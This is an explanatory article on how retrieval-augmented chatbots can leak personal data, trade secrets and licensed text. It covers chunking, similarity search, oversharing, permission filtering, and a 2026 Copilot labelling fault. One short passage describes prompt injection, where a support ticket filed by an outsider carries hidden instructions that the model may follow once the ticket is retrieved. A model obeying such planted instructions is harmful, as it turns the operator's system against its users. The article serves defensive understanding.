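# Privacy and Intellectual-Property Exposure from the Document Stores of AI Chatbots

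## How a chatbot answers from an organisation's own documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a technique in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question using passages that a search component retrieves from an outside collection when the question is asked. Organisations use it because a language model on its own has no information about recent events or the contents of their internal files. With RAG, a manufacturer's chatbot can answer from its service manuals, or a hospital's from its treatment protocols, without retraining the model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced and named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, using Wikipedia as the collection.

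Unlike Wikipedia, much of the material that organisations now connect to RAG chatbots is private, and users can reach it by typing a question in plain language. Whether a salary list or an unpublished design reaches the wrong person depends on how the system selects passages and where copies of them end up.

An invented firm, used here as an example, makes bedside pumps that feed drugs into patients' veins at a set rate. It runs a public support chatbot for customers, mostly nurses and hospital technicians, and an assistant for staff. Both search the same store, the collection of documents, passages and vectors behind a RAG chatbot. The store holds 50,000 short passages: 12,000 from product manuals, 30,000 from customer support tickets, 3,000 from personnel files, 4,000 from engineers' design notes and 1,000 from technical standards licensed from a publisher. The firm intends the public chatbot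 to use only manuals and tickets, and relies on a permission filter, which limits retrieval to passages the asker may read.

### One question, from start to finish

Most of the work happens before anyone asks the chatbot a question. Software extracts the text of each document, removes page numbers and running headers, and cuts the rest into short passages called chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. Cutting at a fixed length is simple, but it can separate a warning from the dose it applies to. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), joint guidance from Germany's data-protection authorities, describes an alternative in which a second language model divides the text by meaning.

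An embedding model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. Microsoft's documentation for its Copilot assistant gives the example of a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words such as "elated" and "amazed", which a keyword search would miss. A vector database stores the embeddings and finds those nearest to a new one. It usually stores the text of the chunks too, which makes it a second readable copy of the documents.

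Now a nurse types into the public chatbot: "The pump keeps sounding its blocked-line alarm. What should I do?" The same embedding model converts the question into a list of numbers, and the retriever, the component that picks chunks for the language model, compares this list with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a chunk *d*, it is

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

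The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the lengths of the two lists, treated as arrows in space, so that only their directions count. A score of 1 means the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have little to do with each other. (Some systems, the original one among them, rank by the numerator alone.)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three per embedding to keep the arithmetic short. The embedding of the nurse's question is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5.

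| Chunk | Embedding | Numerator | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual: what to do about a blocked-line alarm | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Ticket: another nurse reports the same alarm | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| Manual: warranty terms | (2, −1, 2) | 2 | 3 | 2 / 15 = 0.13 |

The retriever returns the *k* highest-scoring chunks, where the system's designer sets *k*. If *k* is 2, it returns the manual passage and the ticket but not the warranty terms. It ranks the 42,000 chunks from manuals and tickets in the firm's real store the same way, usually with a shortcut that avoids scoring every one.

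The second-ranked ticket also contains the other nurse's name and direct telephone number. It ranks high because it describes the same fault. The score does not account for confidentiality, so the search retrieves the telephone number with the rest of the ticket. A plain top-*k* search also always returns something, unless the designer has set a minimum score. If a visitor asks about parking, it still passes on the two closest chunks, however poor the match.

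Software then pastes the chosen chunks into the prompt, the text that the language model receives, together with the question and usually some standing instructions. Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Security and Privacy*, write the whole sequence compactly. From a question *q* and a knowledge base *D*, the retriever *R* produces a small set of documents *D<sub>q</sub>*. The generator *G*, which is the language model, turns the pair into an answer:

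$$D_q = R(q, D), \qquad y = G(q, D_q)$$

The answer *y* depends on the store only through *D<sub>q</sub>*, so a chunk that the retriever leaves out cannot appear in the answer. The model receives the full text of each chunk that the retriever picks, including any telephone number in it, whether or not the answer repeats it.

A chatbot's answer can draw on what the model learned in training as well as on the document store. On one standard test in the 2020 experiments, the system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer. The German authorities add that a model may reproduce what it learned in training even where a document contradicts it. A private detail in an answer is therefore not proof of a leak from the store.

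### Why the store differs from training data

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and spreads what the model learns from a text across them. RAG assembles a new prompt for each question and leaves the weights unchanged.

Lewis and colleagues demonstrated the separation by swapping one document store for another without retraining any part of the system. They built one store from Wikipedia as of December 2016 and another as of December 2018, then asked the system who held each of 82 world-leader posts whose holders had changed between those dates. With the 2016 store, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 store, 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

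This is an advantage for an organisation with confidential files. When an employee leaves the pump firm and asks it to erase her file, the firm can find and remove the chunks, provided that it deletes both the source document and the entries in the vector database. It can also restrict parts of the store by role. If a model were trained on the same personnel files, nobody could specify which users may draw on which parts of its weights, and the Datenschutzkonferenz regards people's rights over data inside models as a largely unsolved problem. For these reasons, the German authorities accept that even health data and criminal records may go into a RAG store, if the operator meets the legal requirements and does not also train the model on this data.

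The drawback of this design is that the model can easily copy the documents word for word. A model reproduces only some of its training text verbatim, but a retrieved chunk is in the prompt in full. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) measured how much copying happens in ordinary use, when nobody is trying to extract text. They gave four open models questions from five public collections, along with retrieved passages. On average, between 28% and 40% of an answer's words, depending on the model, were in verbatim runs of at least five words.

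Making answers more faithful to the documents can increase the share copied from them. When the researchers trained one of the models with a reward for sentences that the passages supported, its copied share on one collection rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14. A copied sentence is almost always supported, so copying is the easiest way to earn the reward. All four models were small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the percentages may not carry over to large commercial models. But the incentive to copy applies more widely, because operators want a support chatbot to stick to the manual, and the surest way to do that is to repeat its text. Repeating the firm's licensed standards raises a copyright question even when no personal data is involved.

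### Assistants that search for themselves

The pump firm's chatbots retrieve once per question. This works badly when the answer is spread across several places that do not resemble the question, for instance when a ticket mentions a part number and a design note explains the part. Newer systems let the model run the search itself. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the classical pipeline, which performs one fixed retrieval, with "agentic" systems, in which the model decides when to search, what for and how, and can refine its query after reading the first results. Some systems need no prepared index. For example, *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) includes an agent that works through a company's raw files with ordinary file operations, much as a programmer would.

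Commercial assistants now search more than a curated set of manuals. Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats and meetings among the sources. Copilot also relies on an organisation-wide index of SharePoint documents, which Microsoft creates for every customer; administrators can exclude individual sites but cannot switch the index off. OpenAI's *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT*, from October 2025, describes a feature that runs several searches per question and could, for example, prepare a client briefing from Slack messages, emails, call notes and support tickets. OpenAI's *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* documents the current version, in which ChatGPT may also use connected apps without the user selecting the feature. Both companies limit retrieval to content the user is already allowed to open.

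Even with that limit, two differences from the pump firm's simple chatbot remain. First, one question can bring together fragments that no single document contained, drawn from mail and chat that their writers never prepared for a wider audience. Second, some assistants can take actions as well as answer questions. Anthropic's *Set up the Microsoft 365 connector* describes optional tools that let its model, Claude, send email and Teams messages on a user's behalf, so retrieved text can be sent in a message as well as shown in the on-screen answer.

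### Where content can leave

*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 72 papers on privacy in RAG and sorts the leaks by the stage where they begin. The telephone number in the support ticket passes through all of these stages.

The number first appears in the source files, here an export from the firm's ticketing system. Such files can leak through an unprotected cloud folder or an email attachment, and people often write personal details into them without realising that the file will later be indexed for a chatbot. The number is next stored in the vector database, where weak authentication or a wrong setting can expose the chunks and their embeddings directly. The embeddings alone pose some risk because attackers can reconstruct text from them, but Bodea and colleagues found no papers on protecting the text stored alongside them.

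When the nurse asks about the alarm, the number enters the prompt as part of a retrieved chunk. If an outside company hosts the language model, the chunk leaves the firm's systems at this point, even if the answer never mentions it. Anyone who controls the retrieval software could alter the ranking to favour particular chunks. The model then produces the answer, which is the only stage the person asking can see.

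Finally, many systems log questions and answers for troubleshooting or compliance, and OpenAI gives administrators of its Enterprise service access to conversation logs. A log can hold secrets that were never in the store, for example when a manager asks the staff assistant how to handle a named employee's illness, or an engineer pastes in half a design and asks for comments. It also keeps information that has been deleted from the store. If the firm removes the ticket next month, the number remains in every saved conversation that quoted it.

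### Who might obtain it

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by their access to the system and their prior knowledge of its documents. An outsider sees only questions and answers, while an insider can inspect the embeddings or the model. Someone who already has part of a document can ask much more specific questions about the rest. A stranger on the pump firm's website has neither advantage, while a former database administrator may have both.

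An employee curious about a colleague's pay needs no technical skill to ask the staff assistant. If the personnel file is readable by more people than its owner intended, the assistant will find it faster than the employee could by browsing. Bodea and colleagues note that research on protecting source data has focused on redacting what end users might see, and much less on unauthorised people inside the organisation. An outside user, perhaps working for a competitor, can ask the public chatbot many questions and piece the answers together.

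Someone can add a document without ever opening either chatbot. For example, anyone can file a support ticket with the pump firm. The ticket becomes a chunk, and if the retriever picks that chunk, the language model may follow instructions hidden in it. An intruder in the infrastructure can copy the database or the logs without using the chatbot.

The classification by access and knowledge covers only adversaries, so it leaves out the nurse with the blocked line. She asked a sensible question about an alarm, and the reply may include a stranger's name and telephone number. Security tools are unlikely to flag the exchange because it looks like the service the firm meant to provide.

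## What organisations put into these stores

The telephone number in the pump firm's support ticket matters most to the nurse who gave it. Elsewhere in the same store, a pay slip matters to an employee, a valve design to the firm itself, and a licensed standard to its publisher. Four kinds of legal protection cover most of this material, and a single document can fall under more than one.

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A ticket without a name can still be personal data if the hospital and shift identify one nurse. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Contractual confidence covers whatever the parties have promised to keep confidential, for example in a non-disclosure agreement. Copyright protects the wording of a text or the lines of a drawing, even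 when anyone can buy a copy, but does not protect the facts they contain.

| Content | Whose interest is at stake | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel and pay records | Employees and applicants | Personal data |
| Customer tickets and chat logs | Customers and anyone they mention | Personal data; contractual confidence if the customer is a business |
| Health and financial records | Patients and account holders; the organisation, for its own accounts | Personal data, with stricter rules for health; trade secret for unpublished accounts |
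| Passwords and access keys | The account's owner and everyone whose data it opens | Mostly contractual confidence |
| Research, designs, source code, strategy papers | The organisation | Trade secret; copyright in the text, code and drawings |
| Documents held for clients | The client | Contractual confidence; often the client's trade secrets too |
| Licensed publications | Publishers and authors | Copyright and the terms of the licence |
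| Past conversations kept as memory | Whoever typed them and whoever they wrote about | Usually personal data; otherwise it depends on what people typed |

### Records about people

For *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry*, Brehme, Dornauer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 practitioners between April and June 2025 about the RAG systems they were building. One, at a banking-software company, described retrieving information from human-resources documents, a term that covers anything from a holiday policy to a salary list. Another, at a media company, had a system for finding information about other employees and their teams' group messages. It is hard to keep personal information out of group messages, because colleagues use them to mention illness, lateness and one another. The same interviewee worried that someone could misuse the system to collect data on employees.

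Two other interviewees had connected ticketing systems. Tickets suit a support chatbot well because they contain real customer questions and the answers that worked, but they also identify the customers who asked.

A health chatbot may need sensitive data to be useful. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) describes two chatbots that Oscar Health, an American health insurer, offers its members. They use medical records, insurance claims and customer-service interactions to personalise their answers. OpenAI does not specify whether they search an index or fetch each record live. Either way, Oscar cannot leave the records out without losing that personalisation, so members' privacy depends on keeping one person's records out of another's answers.

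Some financial records belong to customers and others to the organisation itself. As an example of the latter, OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, reports that the company's own finance team uses its AI tools with profit-and-loss data, emails about banking projects and material for investors. Unpublished results like these are valuable because outsiders do not have them.

### Secrets, designs and other people's documents

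People leave passwords in ordinary text because it is convenient. Orca Security, a company that sells cloud-security software, found an open vector database behind a support-ticket system. Customers had sent in their passwords so that staff could look into a fault. The passwords still worked and opened accounts on other companies' platforms. Orca gives no counts, so its finding doesn't show how common this is. Access keys can also arrive through conversations. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, warns that developers seeking help paste logs and configuration text containing keys into chatbots.

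*RAGSmith* (2025) lists many forms of engineering knowledge: specifications, tickets, long reports, architecture diagrams, meeting transcripts and postmortems (the reviews that engineers write after a failure). One small software company in Brehme and colleagues' interviews gave its assistant access to internal wikis, tickets and source code. According to OpenAI, staff at the vaccine maker Moderna use ChatGPT to work through evidence packs of up to 300 pages when they draft the blueprint for a new product. Some of the most valuable documents are rough notes. If the pump firm's engineers write down why a valve failed in testing, a competitor who reads the note can avoid a year of the same mistakes.

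Consultancies, law firms and contractors also hold documents they have promised others to keep secret. Consultancies run assistants over their own files, as McKinsey does with Lilli, but there is little public evidence about client papers in such stores. The closest evidence comes from Brehme and colleagues, who reported that five of the 13 practitioners, including one at a consultancy and one at an engineering company, had trouble managing access and keeping data from different projects separate. Suppose a consultancy advises two rival pump makers. If the assistant quotes the first client's plans to the team working for the second, the consultancy has probably broken its promise, even though nobody outside the consultancy has seen the plans.

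Organisations have the most reason to copy licensed publications word for word where the text is most likely to belong to someone else. *RAGSmith* describes biomedical systems that search research papers and trial reports and must quote them exactly, and legal systems that must answer with a passage copied from a statute or judgment. Unlike most statutes, journal articles and technical standards often cannot be copied freely. Licensing was a minor concern for most of the practitioners whom Brehme and colleagues interviewed, and several had not considered it. The two who did worry were thinking about the use of generated text, not the right to load a publisher's documents.

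The last kind of content comes from the chatbot's users. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* that developers now use retrieval as memory for AI agents. The system saves earlier exchanges and looks them up when they seem relevant. OpenAI's finance team deliberately does something similar, using its finished answers to investors as material for later ones. Bodea and colleagues warn that saved questions and answers can resurface in another user's session. A manager's question about an employee's illness, once saved, could be retrieved like any other chunk.

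In *Department stores and online retailers exposed in AI chatbot logs*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler (2026) reports finding three unprotected databases from an AI assistant that handled retailers' chats and phone calls. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts, audio recordings and transcribed calls. These were logs, and Fowler does not establish that the assistant searched them for its answers.

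### How sensitive material gets in

A salary list usually gets into a chatbot because someone connects the source that contains it. Hardly anyone chooses to add the list itself. OpenAI describes connectors that copy data from GitHub (a service for storing code), SharePoint, Dropbox and Box ahead of time so that ChatGPT can answer faster. An administrator can also set up a Google Drive source that employees can use without each connecting it themselves. Connecting a single source can bring in years of files, most of them older than the chatbot.

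Old drafts can end up in the store along with final documents. Suppose the pump firm once planned redundancies, and an early draft of the plan named the people who would go, while the final version gave only numbers. Both files are still in the same folder, and the indexing software treats them alike. If an employee asks the chatbot about the plan, the draft with the names may well score higher because it has more detail.

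Attachments accumulate in much the same way. Malwarebytes' *AI chatbot provider exposes 346,000 customer files* reports that WotNot, which supplies chatbots to other businesses, exposed files including identity documents, résumés and medical records. WotNot said it typically advises customers to delete such files after moving them to their own systems. The files were in file storage rather than a RAG store, but a connector pointed at a folder like that would index everything in it.

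Support tickets are different, because companies often add them deliberately to improve a bot. In the clearest case, the security company UpGuard (2025) found a chatbot in May 2025 that anyone on the internet could use without logging in. The chatbot was built with LlamaIndex, open-source software for connecting documents to a language model. It belonged to a French company that sells time-tracking software, and the company had given it a file of its customer support tickets.

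UpGuard's researchers typed a one-word greeting, and the bot offered them the entire file to download. The file contained about 10,000 lines of real ticket data, including around 175 email addresses from some 90 companies. Every message they reviewed included a person's name. In one ticket, an employee complained that the system had counted a day's leave wrongly and taken five hours from their overtime balance. The people in the file worked for the French company's customers, and many may never have known the chatbot existed.

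Getting the file offline took more than two weeks. UpGuard emailed the company on 16 May and then wrote to its chief executive and other managers, without result. It contacted the French data-protection authority twice. On 29 May it tried an email address it had found in the leaked tickets, and by 2 June the file was no longer accessible.

A login would have kept strangers out of the French company's bot, though every authorised user could still have downloaded the tickets. Removing the names and addresses first (a later section covers how well that works) would have made the open bot much less harmful. UpGuard found about 50 LlamaIndex installations, a third of them working and open to anyone, and this was the worst. In a separate survey of open databases, UpGuard (2025) found an e-commerce service that had also loaded customers' words, in this case support chat logs, apparently so that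 its bot could learn from earlier conversations. Most of the open databases in that survey held little unique data.

### What surveys show about connected sources

There appears to be no representative survey of what these stores hold. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of AI agents that organisations already use, provides the closest independent figure. Among the teams that answered a question about data, 69% reported that their agent retrieved confidential or sensitive information, and 34.5% that it retrieved lasting public data. At most 29 teams answered, so even if they were a random sample, the true share of agents retrieving confidential or sensitive information could plausibly be from about 51% to 83%. Not all of these agents are chatbots.

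OpenAI has a much larger customer base, and an interest in showing that its customers use its products heavily. In December 2025 it reported that roughly one in four enterprises had not yet turned on connectors to company data, which implies that about three in four had. Use by individual employees is lower. *Enterprise signals* reports on plugins, add-ons that can link ChatGPT to company data and tools. In a given week, 21% of active users work with a plugin at the tenth of firms that use AI most intensively, compared with 9% at typical firms. Low use does not mean that little is stored, though, if the system indexes documents in advance, because a salary list, for example, stays in the index however few employees search it.

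If OpenAI's figures and two vendor-sponsored surveys are roughly right, many firms have connected files that they have not yet sorted. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 325 business leaders in a study commissioned by the document-software company Hyland (AI Magazine, 2026). Only 39% of them considered their unstructured data, such as emails and PDFs, at least prepared for use with AI (The Letter Two, 2026). In *The state of AI in the enterprise*, a survey by the online file-storage company Box, about a third of respondents had formal standards for how agents access company data. Hyland and Box both sell remedies for the problem they measured.

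Orca, UpGuard, Malwarebytes and ExpressVPN, which published Fowler's report, all sell security or privacy products. Their findings also come from systems left open, so they over-represent careless operators and abandoned experiments. A search for open systems would not find a well-run hospital's store, however sensitive its contents.

Better data is hard to get because the contents are confidential. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) draws its test questions from the operational logs of Chinese enterprises, but personal and proprietary details were removed first, and the raw logs could not be released. Researchers who study attacks therefore tend to use substitute data. Qi and colleagues filled their test stores with online medical consultations, emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, text from Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. Leakage from Enron's emails is a fair guide to leakage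 from other mailboxes, but a weaker guide to leakage from a store of valve designs.

### When harmless chunks add up

Sorting content by kind assumes that each chunk is either sensitive or harmless by itself. Suppose the pump firm connects its staff assistant to rotas, travel bookings and supplier invoices, and lets every employee search them. Among the new chunks are these:

- A rota has the finance director, the head of engineering and the chief lawyer out of the office from 9 to 11 March, with the note "Heron".
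- A travel booking has the same people flying to Aarhus, in Denmark, on 9 March.
- A translation agency's invoice, with the reference "Heron", charges for putting a set of annual accounts and employment contracts into English.

Each document is routine office paperwork on its own, but together they suggest that the firm is about to buy a Danish company and has not announced it. A business has little reason to translate another company's employment contracts unless it expects to take on the staff. If only one manufacturer in Aarhus makes pump sensors, a reader can also identify the target.

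A single search for "acquisition" might miss all of this, since none of the chunks mentions a purchase. But an employee who has noticed the word "Heron" on a rota can ask the assistant what it is. The first search returns the rota and the invoice, which both mention Heron, but not the flight booking, which doesn't. An assistant that runs its own searches can then search for the names and dates on the rota and find the booking.

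The permission filter does not help, because it checks chunks one at a time and the employee may read each of them. Nor could anyone review the combinations in advance. Even the firm's original 50,000 chunks form about 21 trillion different sets of three:

$$\binom{50{,}000}{3}\approx 2.1\times 10^{13}$$

Assistants already make small inferences of this sort. When an UpGuard researcher asked one of the open LlamaIndex bots what year a document was from, it replied that the text gave no date but that digits in the filename matched a date in April 2025. On a larger scale, OpenAI suggests using ChatGPT to plan a software release by combining unfinished items in the code, related tickets and unresolved bug reports from engineers' chat channels, which produces a list of an unreleased product's known defects.

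Nobody seems to have measured how often employees learn a secret this way, and a patient colleague could always have pieced Heron together by hand. The problem is difficult for the firm because it wants the assistant to gather scattered information. One of Brehme and colleagues' interviewees valued RAG for this ability. Two others recommended a separate system for each project or department. The pump firm could give the Heron team its own store, but somebody would have to realise that the rota and the flight booking belong in it.

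## Answers that show people documents they should not see

In the Heron example, the firm had deliberately given the employee access to every file but failed to foresee how their contents would combine. A simpler failure involves a single file that the employee was never meant to see. This can happen without an attack, when someone asks an ordinary question and the assistant answers from a document that was open to too many people or whose access restrictions the chatbot's software has lost.

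### Files that were readable but hard to find

On 1 December 2026 Kyler Cheatham, who runs a technology advisory firm, posted a comic sketch on TikTok in which an employee called Brenda asks Microsoft's Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. John (2026), in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security researchers take the scenario seriously. One of them, Michael Bargury of the start-up Zenity, spoke of "many cases" in which AI agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had it. That phrase gives no specific number, and Zenity sells tools for policing such agents.

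Bargury's explanation is more useful than his estimate. He argues that companies set up their permission systems for humans and relied on the effort of looking to deter the overly curious. Oversharing, where more people can read a file than its owner intended, was common long before chatbots. Microsoft says it happens in SharePoint, its file-sharing system, when people save documents in a folder without checking who can open it, or share with a large group because that is easier than naming individuals.

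Most of these mistakes did little harm because nobody came across the files. If an employee can open 40,000 files and spends a minute on each, reading them all takes 667 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Keyword search is faster, but only for someone who guesses the right words. Search by meaning doesn't require the right words, so Brenda's question about her goals can bring up a plan she doesn't know exists.

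Copilot shows users only content they already have permission to open, but this does not protect files that have been shared too widely. Microsoft calls such oversharing one of the most common risks organisations face when they deploy Copilot, and warns that users might think Copilot exposed an overshared file. The permissions are wrong with or without Copilot, but the damage comes from somebody reading the file, and Copilot makes that far more likely.

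One of Microsoft's remedies restores some of the obscurity that files had before Copilot. An administrator can hide a site from organisation-wide search and from Copilot's searches, according to Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content*. People who could open the files still can, and Copilot will still work on a file that someone has open. This gives administrators time to correct the permissions, which takes longer (a later section covers permission reviews).

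In CoreView's *Two-thirds of enterprises delay Microsoft Copilot*, published in July 2026, 66% of surveyed organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView surveyed 279 IT and security decision-makers at organisations that use Microsoft 365, 86% of them in the United States. The company sells software for cleaning up SharePoint permissions and promoted it in the same announcement.

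The figure also calls for caution because 73% of top executives reported a delay or cancellation of Copilot, against 60% of managers, although people at the same company should give the same answer. The two groups may work at different companies or mean different things by a delay. A second statistic is even harder to interpret because the sources describe it differently. CoreView says that 73% of respondents worry that AI is already surfacing sensitive information internally, while Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, says that 73% of delaying organisations cited such a concern as their reason. Under either description, the survey measures worry rather than actual leaks.

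### How correct permissions get lost

Correct permissions on the original files offer no protection if the chatbot's software ignores them. A file system attaches permissions to the document. Cutting the document into chunks creates new records in another database, which has no information about who could open the original unless someone copies it there. If the pump firm restricts a personnel file to three people in human resources and the file becomes eight chunks, all eight need the same restriction.

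Microsoft engineers used document permissions to limit search results for a customer that wanted briefings tailored to different groups of users and drawn from highly sensitive SharePoint files. When they built the index, they stored each document's permissions in fields beside its text, and the search filtered on those fields. They identified users and groups by fixed ID numbers.

A chatbot can also expose documents through the account it uses. Indexing software often needs its own account with broad read access. If the chatbot answers questions through the same account without checking who is asking, every user in effect gets that account's rights. An intern at the pump firm could then ask about the chief executive's pay, and the file system would allow the request because the account has permission to read the pay records. The Microsoft engineers limited the damage from such a mistake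 by giving their application access only to selected sites.

Permissions also change after the index is built. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* distinguishes connectors that fetch files live from connectors that copy them into an outside index. With live fetching, SharePoint checks the user's rights on each request. Copying creates what Microsoft calls a "stale permissions window". If the pump firm takes an engineer off a secret project at nine in the morning and the connector next synchronises at midnight, the assistant can keep answering her from the project's files for 15 hours. Microsoft wrote the paper to promote Copilot over rivals such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, but the delay results from keeping a copy, regardless of the vendor.

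When an assistant summarises a restricted file, the summary has no restrictions until somebody adds them. An executive who saves the summary in a team folder gives it the folder's permissions, and locking or deleting the original later does not affect the summary. The same is true of answers that the system stores for reuse. Microsoft recommends checking permissions again whenever a tool uses a stored item, and purging the item quickly when someone loses access.

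All of these checks apply to the person asking, but other people may also read the output. For example, a buyer at the pump firm might ask the assistant to draft a reply to a supplier. The permission filter lets the assistant use an internal note giving the highest price the firm will pay, because the buyer is allowed to read it, and the draft may hint at that price. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that software should check permissions for everyone who will receive the output. They are concerned mainly with senders who plant instructions in an email, which a later section covers, but the check would also prevent the buyer's mistake. However, a draft based only on documents the supplier is allowed to read would leave out most of what makes the assistant useful, and many firms will prefer to trust the buyer to read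 the draft before sending it.

### The Copilot fault of February 2026

Organisations sometimes want an assistant to ignore material that the user is allowed to read. In Microsoft 365, an administrator can write a data-loss-prevention rule that makes Copilot skip every email and file with a "Confidential" label. In early 2026 these rules failed for some emails, and Copilot Chat summarised labelled messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

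According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February blamed a "code issue". By 10 February, Microsoft was rolling out a fix, which it expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The users had written the affected emails themselves. Microsoft conceded that Copilot should have excluded these emails and said it had deployed a corrected configuration worldwide.

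By that account, the fault was much less serious than showing one employee another's mail. But Copilot still processed text that organisations had decided to keep away from it, and a user could have pasted the resulting summary, without its label, into something more widely shared. Office365ITPros considered the drafts a minor matter but asked how Microsoft's testing had missed a folder as obvious as Sent Items. To find the fault, customers would have had to send a labelled test message and ask Copilot about it, because their settings were correct and reviewing them would not have revealed the problem.

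A label that works in one assistant may have no effect in another. In tests on 18 May 2026, Microsoft applied a rule to a labelled SharePoint file and asked four assistants to summarise the file. The rule stopped Copilot, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all read the file. Microsoft makes this result sound worse than it is, since the rule was meant to block Copilot. Still, an administrator who expects the label to keep every assistant from reading the file would be mistaken.

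### Filtering before the search, after it, or not at all

A system can apply permissions at three points. It can search only the chunks the asker may read, search everything and then discard the forbidden results, or give the language model everything and instruct it to withhold what the asker should not see.

| Method | What reaches the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the search | The best *k* permitted chunks | Harder to make fast in a large store |
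| Filter after the search | Whatever remains of the top *k* | Often too little, sometimes nothing |
| Instruct the model | All of the top *k*, forbidden chunks included | The model may disclose them |

Imagine that the pump firm hires a contractor to update the manuals for one pump. She may read 2,500 of the store's 50,000 chunks, or 5%, and *k* is 10. If the system filters before the search, it ranks her 2,500 chunks and returns the best ten. If it filters afterwards, it ranks all 50,000, takes the top ten and removes those that she may not read. Assume for the moment that permission and relevance are independent, so that each of the ten has a 5% chance of being readable. The average number left, and the chance that none is left, are then

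$$10 \times 0.05 = 0.5, \qquad (1-0.05)^{10} \approx 0.60$$

About three times in five, the contractor gets nothing, even if some of her 2,500 chunks answer the question well. The system can compensate by fetching more chunks at the start, but it has to fetch 200 to leave an average of ten that she can read, and it will still end up with fewer than ten about 45% of the time.

In practice, a document's relevance to a question is seldom independent of whether the person asking may read it. The contractor mostly asks about her own pump, whose manuals she may read, so she will usually be allowed to see more of the top ten documents than calculated. If she asks about salaries, she will be allowed to see fewer, because nearly all of the top ten will be forbidden.

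### What good filtering costs

Either kind of filter keeps forbidden text away from the model if the permissions are right and the software applies them before it assembles the prompt. Filtering before the search also gives fuller results, but it conflicts with the shortcut that makes large vector databases fast. Many of these databases link each embedding to its near neighbours and search by following the links towards the closest matches. When most of the neighbours are forbidden, the search mostly examines chunks that it cannot return and may never reach some that it could.

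Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, express the extra effort as an inflation factor:

$$\lambda=\frac{\text{chunks in the index}}{\text{chunks in the index that the asker may read}}$$

For the contractor, λ is 50,000 / 2,500 = 20, so a search of the shared index must consider about 20 times as many candidates. Using a separate index for each role (a job function with its own permissions) avoids this, but stores each chunk once for every role that may read it. In the three collections that Han and colleagues used, separate indexes would have taken 5 to 15 times as much space as a single index.

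Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, sought a compromise between speed and storage. They gave 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles access to different parts of a million Wikipedia passages, and grouped the passages into overlapping indexes that each suited several roles. They tuned every method to find, on average, 95% of the ten best passages the user was allowed to read. When permissions followed a company-like hierarchy and the average user could read 3.6% of the collection, their system answered up to six times as fast as filtering afterwards and used 1.4 times as much storage.

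The gain depends heavily on the pattern of permissions. When Zhong and colleagues assigned permissions at random, the system was only 1.3 times as fast, for 1.9 times the storage. When the average user could read more than a quarter of the collection, even having a separate index for each role was barely faster than filtering afterwards. Building an index for every combination of roles that users held took up to 408 times the storage.

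Han and colleagues divide the store more finely, into blocks of chunks that exactly the same roles may read. Their software copies or merges blocks until it reaches a set storage limit. It first searches the blocks the user may read in full, and searches deeper into mixed blocks only if they might hold a closer match to the question than it has already found. With 10% extra storage, it ran 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee on average, depending on the collection. Each team ran its own comparison on simulated permissions, so these ratios are only a rough guide to what a real company would gain.

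The same experiments tested questions on subjects whose documents the asker wasn't allowed to see, like the contractor's question about salaries. The new method still found at least 99% of the ten best permitted results, while filtering a single shared index found between 90% and 93%. The missing results make searches less useful without revealing secrets. They can still matter, as in Han and colleagues' example of a doctor whose search misses a record that would have changed the treatment.

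The pump firm does not need most of this engineering, because the contractor is allowed to read only 2,500 chunks. In these tests, scoring every chunk in turn was faster than the shortcut for groups of up to about 3,000 chunks.

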